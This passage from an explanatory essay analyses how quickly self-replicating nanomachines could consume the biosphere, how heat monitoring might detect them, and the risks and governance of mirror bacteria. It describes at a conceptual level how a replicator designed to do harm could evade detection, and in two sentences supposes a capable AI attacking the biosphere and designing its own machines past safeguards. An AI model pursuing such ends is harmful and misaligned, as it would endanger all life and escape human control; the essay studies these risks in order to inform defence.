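2. At 285 kelvin, the Earth radiates about 1.85 × 10¹⁷ watts. The machines can therefore add the difference, 10¹⁶ watts, which is about 500 times as much power as humanity uses.
3. Converting all living matter at 100 MJ per kilogram releases 5 × 10²³ joules.
4. Dividing 5 × 10²³ by 10¹⁶ gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20.

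Machines that worked faster would make the Earth hotter. In another of his examples, they warm it to a limit of 300 kelvin (27°C). A single machine could grow into a population of 50 million tonnes in under two hours before reaching that limit, having converted only 0.001 per cent of living matter. From then on, each doubling would have to take twice as long as the one before, and the last 17 would take about seven months.

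These times depend heavily on how wasteful the machines are. The table uses Freitas's results for the last doubling, in which half of the machines are built.

| Heat given off per kilogram | Last doubling, with 4°C of warming | Last doubling, with the Earth at the boiling point of water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 MJ | 19 months | 12 days |
| 10 MJ | 2 months | 28 hours |
| 1 MJ | 6 days | 3 hours |
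| 0.1 MJ | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas defends 100 MJ as typical of designs that make no special effort to save energy, and expects the first machines to be built this way. The computer scientist Hal Finney objected in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000), a post to a futurist mailing list, that a replicator meant to escape notice would be designed to waste as little energy as possible. Plants already use less than 100 MJ, and Drexler thinks 0.1 MJ may be possible in theory. At 10 MJ, the seven months shrink to three weeks.

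The 20-month estimate appears too long even for wasteful machines, based on another figure in Freitas's paper. Burning all living matter would release only about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat in the calculation, so machines powered only by the living matter they consumed could not produce the rest. If they used half of that energy in the last doubling, they could complete that doubling in about two months without exceeding 4°C of warming.

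### Machines on the seabed and in the air

Freitas also considers replicators that grow out of sight before they attack anything living. One type lives on the seabed and feeds on methane and dissolved carbon dioxide, which hold more than ten times as much carbon as all living things. He assumes that instruments would notice a temperature difference of 1°C across 100 metres of water near the bottom. In still water, that difference corresponds to a heat flow of 0.005 watts per square metre, or about 2 × 10¹² watts over the whole seabed. If each machine takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself, the population giving off that much heat weighs

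2 × 10¹² × 1,000 / 10⁸ = 2 × 10⁷ kilograms.

People could therefore detect the machines at about 20 million kilograms, before they had used a billionth of the available carbon.

That threshold is almost certainly too low. The paper puts the natural heat flow from the Earth's interior at 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times the signal that the instruments would have to pick out. Heat would also need around 2,000 years to spread through 100 metres of still water, and real currents would blur the signal. But raising the threshold to 200 million kilograms would delay detection by only 3.3 doublings, or 55 minutes. Even if people noticed the machines at the original threshold, the population could grow another billionfold in just over eight hours if nothing slowed it.

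Another type floats in the air and lives on carbon dioxide and sunlight. Starting from one machine, the population would take 1.85 days to reach 1 per cent of the number needed to block the sun. Existing instruments could probably detect the dimming at that point, but the population would reach the full number about three and a half hours later. Freitas proposes launching 88 kilograms of non-replicating robots from each of a million sites to sweep the atmosphere with extremely fine nets. One sweep would take 24 hours, so the sky would be dark for most of a day before the first sweep ended. The defenders could still catch up, because the population stops growing exponentially once the machines block their own light. However, the robots would have to be waiting at the launch sites before anyone detected the replicators.

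Better dust monitors might detect the machines when they have reached only a hundred-millionth of their final number. That would give about 14 hours of warning instead of three and a half.

### Would the warning come in time?

In a second message the next day, Finney described an attack that he thought heat monitoring could not stop. Somebody would scatter billions of machines around the world before the machines started to copy themselves. No single place would need to become conspicuously hot, and the Earth's average temperature would not rise noticeably until the machines had converted about 0.0001 per cent of living matter. Heat output would then have to rise about 70-fold to bring the planet to the boiling point of water, which would take six to seven doublings, or 10 to 12 minutes. Everything would be dead by then, although converting the remaining living matter would take another three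 weeks.

Finney's timing is off because he and Freitas both calculate the temperature at which the Earth would eventually settle, while air, water and wood take time to warm up. With the heat capacities in Freitas's paper, the final output in Finney's example would take nearly an hour and a half to boil the living matter around the machines, even if none of the heat escaped. Warming the whole atmosphere by one degree would take about four hours. Life would last longer than Finney thought, but thermometers would also respond later. His main conclusion still holds. Average temperature is useless as an alarm for anything that doubles every 100 seconds, since making the alarm ten times as sensitive would gain only five and a half minutes.

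Bradbury (2000), who had discussed the paper with Freitas, replied that growth could not be uniform because deserts, polar regions and the open ocean contain too little living matter. The machines would multiply fastest in a few rich areas, where satellites could detect the heat. A worldwide network of briefcase-sized instruments could also monitor air and water for chemical by-products. This is a good answer to an accidental release from one laboratory, but it is weaker against Finney's deliberate attack, since the rich areas would include most forests and farmland. Bradbury thought that anyone irrational enough to want such an attack would probably lack the resources for it. But a capable AI that did not need the biosphere might have both the motive and the resources.

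Another critic, Peter McCluskey (2000), pointed out that the machines could turn a tenth of the local living matter into copies and cut up the rest, leaving the more energetic chemistry for later. The destruction could then spread about ten times as fast for the same heat. McCluskey argued that the heat limit should therefore depend on the least energy needed to disable living things, which nobody in the exchange had worked out.

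McCluskey also doubted that detection was the hardest part. In many cases, people noticed AIDS, wildfires and invading armies early and still could not prevent major harm. Finney had made a similar complaint about the paper's defences. These include tiny robots that enter every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year to look for intruders, which Freitas calculates would take 10²¹ robots using about ten gigawatts in total. Finney thought such a system would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, whereas the replicators it was meant to catch were less energy-efficient than plants. Yudkowsky agreed. The criticism seems fair, because whoever could build the defence could presumably build much better replicators than the ones it was meant to catch.

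Freitas accepts that slow-growing machines would be hard to detect by their heat. In his model, machines that consumed 1 per cent of living matter a year would warm the Earth by only about 0.06°C, less than the normal year-to-year variation. He estimates that new plant growth could replace between 0.4 and 10 per cent of living matter a year. If regrowth could not keep up, people would still have many years to respond, but they would have to find the machines by sampling soil, water and air.

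Freitas's physical argument holds despite these objections. Machines that give off 100 MJ per kilogram cannot convert the whole biosphere in two hours without boiling it, and satellites could probably spot a fast outbreak that began in one place. But his conclusion that early detection would allow an effective defence holds only if the defence already exists and works within minutes or hours. The reassuring periods of many months apply to wasteful machines built to consume everything while keeping the planet cool, and someone designing a replicator to do harm would have no reason to build it that way.

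### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have a more immediate worry about mirror bacteria, replicators that would give off no unusual heat. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Known life builds its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both.

No mirror organism exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* describes creating one as not technically feasible at present and, according to some scientists, more than ten years away. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) recounts how an international group of scientists warned about the risks in *Science* in December 2024. Most of them had started out sceptical of the danger.

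They fear that mirror bacteria could escape what normally keeps bacteria in check. JCVI, an American genetics institute, explains that the immune systems of people, animals and plants recognise invading bacteria by the shapes of their molecules. Immune systems might not recognise the reversed shapes, so an infection could be fatal. Outside the body, viruses and single-celled predators kill large numbers of ordinary bacteria, but they too depend heavily on molecular shape. Animals and people could carry mirror bacteria to new places.

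Food is the natural limit most likely to restrain a mirror bacterium, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it. But The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that populations might still expand if nothing ate them. As with any replicator, growth depends on deaths as well as reproduction. Nobody knows the real rates, but suppose an ordinary soil bacterium doubles every day and predators kill half the population each day, so its numbers stay level. A mirror bacterium with no predators would increase a trillionfold in 40 weeks, even if scarce food let it double only once a week.

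Open dissent among scientists is limited and mostly concerns the degree of danger. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* argues that the immune system is "not completely defenseless" against mirror bacteria. Some natural bacteria have coats made of right-handed amino acids, and a vaccine based on the anthrax coat has produced antibodies. But a second kind of immune response, in which cells cut up foreign proteins and display the pieces, would probably fail. The antibody evidence makes universal fatal infection less certain, but it doesn't show that mirror bacteria would be safe.

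A more favourable article, *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, argues that discussion has focused too much on the dangers and describes mirror bacteria as an exciting field of research, but acknowledges that their behaviour is uncertain even in laboratories and clinics. The review *Microbial Primer* suggests reducing that uncertainty more safely by studying how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror-image nutrients. Because the mismatch between bacteria and nutrients is symmetrical, this gives some idea of how mirror bacteria would fare in nature.

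An outbreak of mirror bacteria would be difficult to find because the Earth has about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria, by the figure Freitas uses, and a mirror bacterium would give off roughly as much heat as any other. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*, published in 2026, proposes testing for light that twists in the opposite direction, which mirrored molecules can emit. Such a test could distinguish mirror bacteria from others, but somebody would still have to sample the right place.

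Treatment might be even harder. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports that existing antibiotics bind less well to the mirrored versions of the molecules they attack. *Microbial Primer* describes effective countermeasures as unlikely but recommends looking for antibiotics that would work.

Policy has therefore concentrated on prevention. According to ECOticias, a Spanish environmental news site, UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two American funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, favours an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. None of these steps would be binding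 on laboratories.

Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue against waiting for evidence of danger, because there are few reliable warning signs and containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. They recommend that the United States commit never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so, and work with China on shared restraint. They also report that some laboratories have said they aim to build a viable mirror cell, whereas the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 did not believe anyone was actively pursuing them. Both statements can be true if the laboratories' goal is still distant, but a voluntary system would depend on knowing which laboratories seriously intend to pursue it.

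### Speed, visibility and removal

The faster machines like those Freitas imagined replicated, the easier they would be to detect by their heat. If a population of M kilograms doubles in T seconds and gives off E joules for each kilogram it builds, it produces about M × E / T watts. A slower population can therefore grow larger before it produces the same amount of heat.

Suppose a satellite detects 3 megawatts coming from a patch of tundra 100 metres across, the same signal as the thousand Autofacs discussed earlier. The table uses an assumed 100 MJ per kilogram.

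| Doubling time | Mass when noticed | Time to grow another millionfold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 seconds | 3 kilograms | 33 minutes |
| 1 day | 2.6 tonnes | 20 days |
| 1 month | 78 tonnes | 20 months |
| 1 year | 950 tonnes | 20 years |

The fastest population is easy to detect while it is still small enough to fit in a shopping bag, but it leaves almost no time to act. A satellite passing over once a week would probably miss the whole episode, so Freitas recommends continuous infrared monitoring from fixed positions above the Earth. The slowest population leaves plenty of time, but it can also avoid detection by spreading out. Over a square kilometre, 950 tonnes of machines would give off only 3 watts per square metre, which is easy to mistake for a natural temperature difference.

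Seeing the machines would not remove them. Freitas calculates that defensive robots can stop a population from growing if their total mass is at least

(time to find and destroy one replicator / time for a replicator to copy itself) × mass of the replicators.

If destroying a replicator takes ten seconds and copying one takes 100, the defenders must weigh a tenth as much as the replicators. For the three-kilogram outbreak, that is 300 grams. But a single machine could become 50 million tonnes within two hours, and after the alarm nobody could build the five million tonnes of defenders that would require.

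Each replicator would also take longer to find as they became scarce, as the goats on Raoul Island did. Once finding each one took more than 100 seconds, the defenders would need more mass than the replicators they were hunting, and the survivors would start to recover. The rat population of Henderson Island recovered through ten doublings, which would take these machines 17 minutes.

Bradbury suggested nuclear weapons as a last resort. They might destroy a single outbreak but could not reach billions of scattered ones without destroying much else. There may be no comparable last resort against mirror bacteria in soil and wild animals.

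Designers could instead give the machines the same choke point as Feynman's Autofacs, which take their instructions from outside. Freitas calls this a broadcast architecture and suggests it as a safer alternative. He also recommends an international moratorium on replicators that can forage for themselves. These measures would help against accidents, but not against an AI that designed its own machines.
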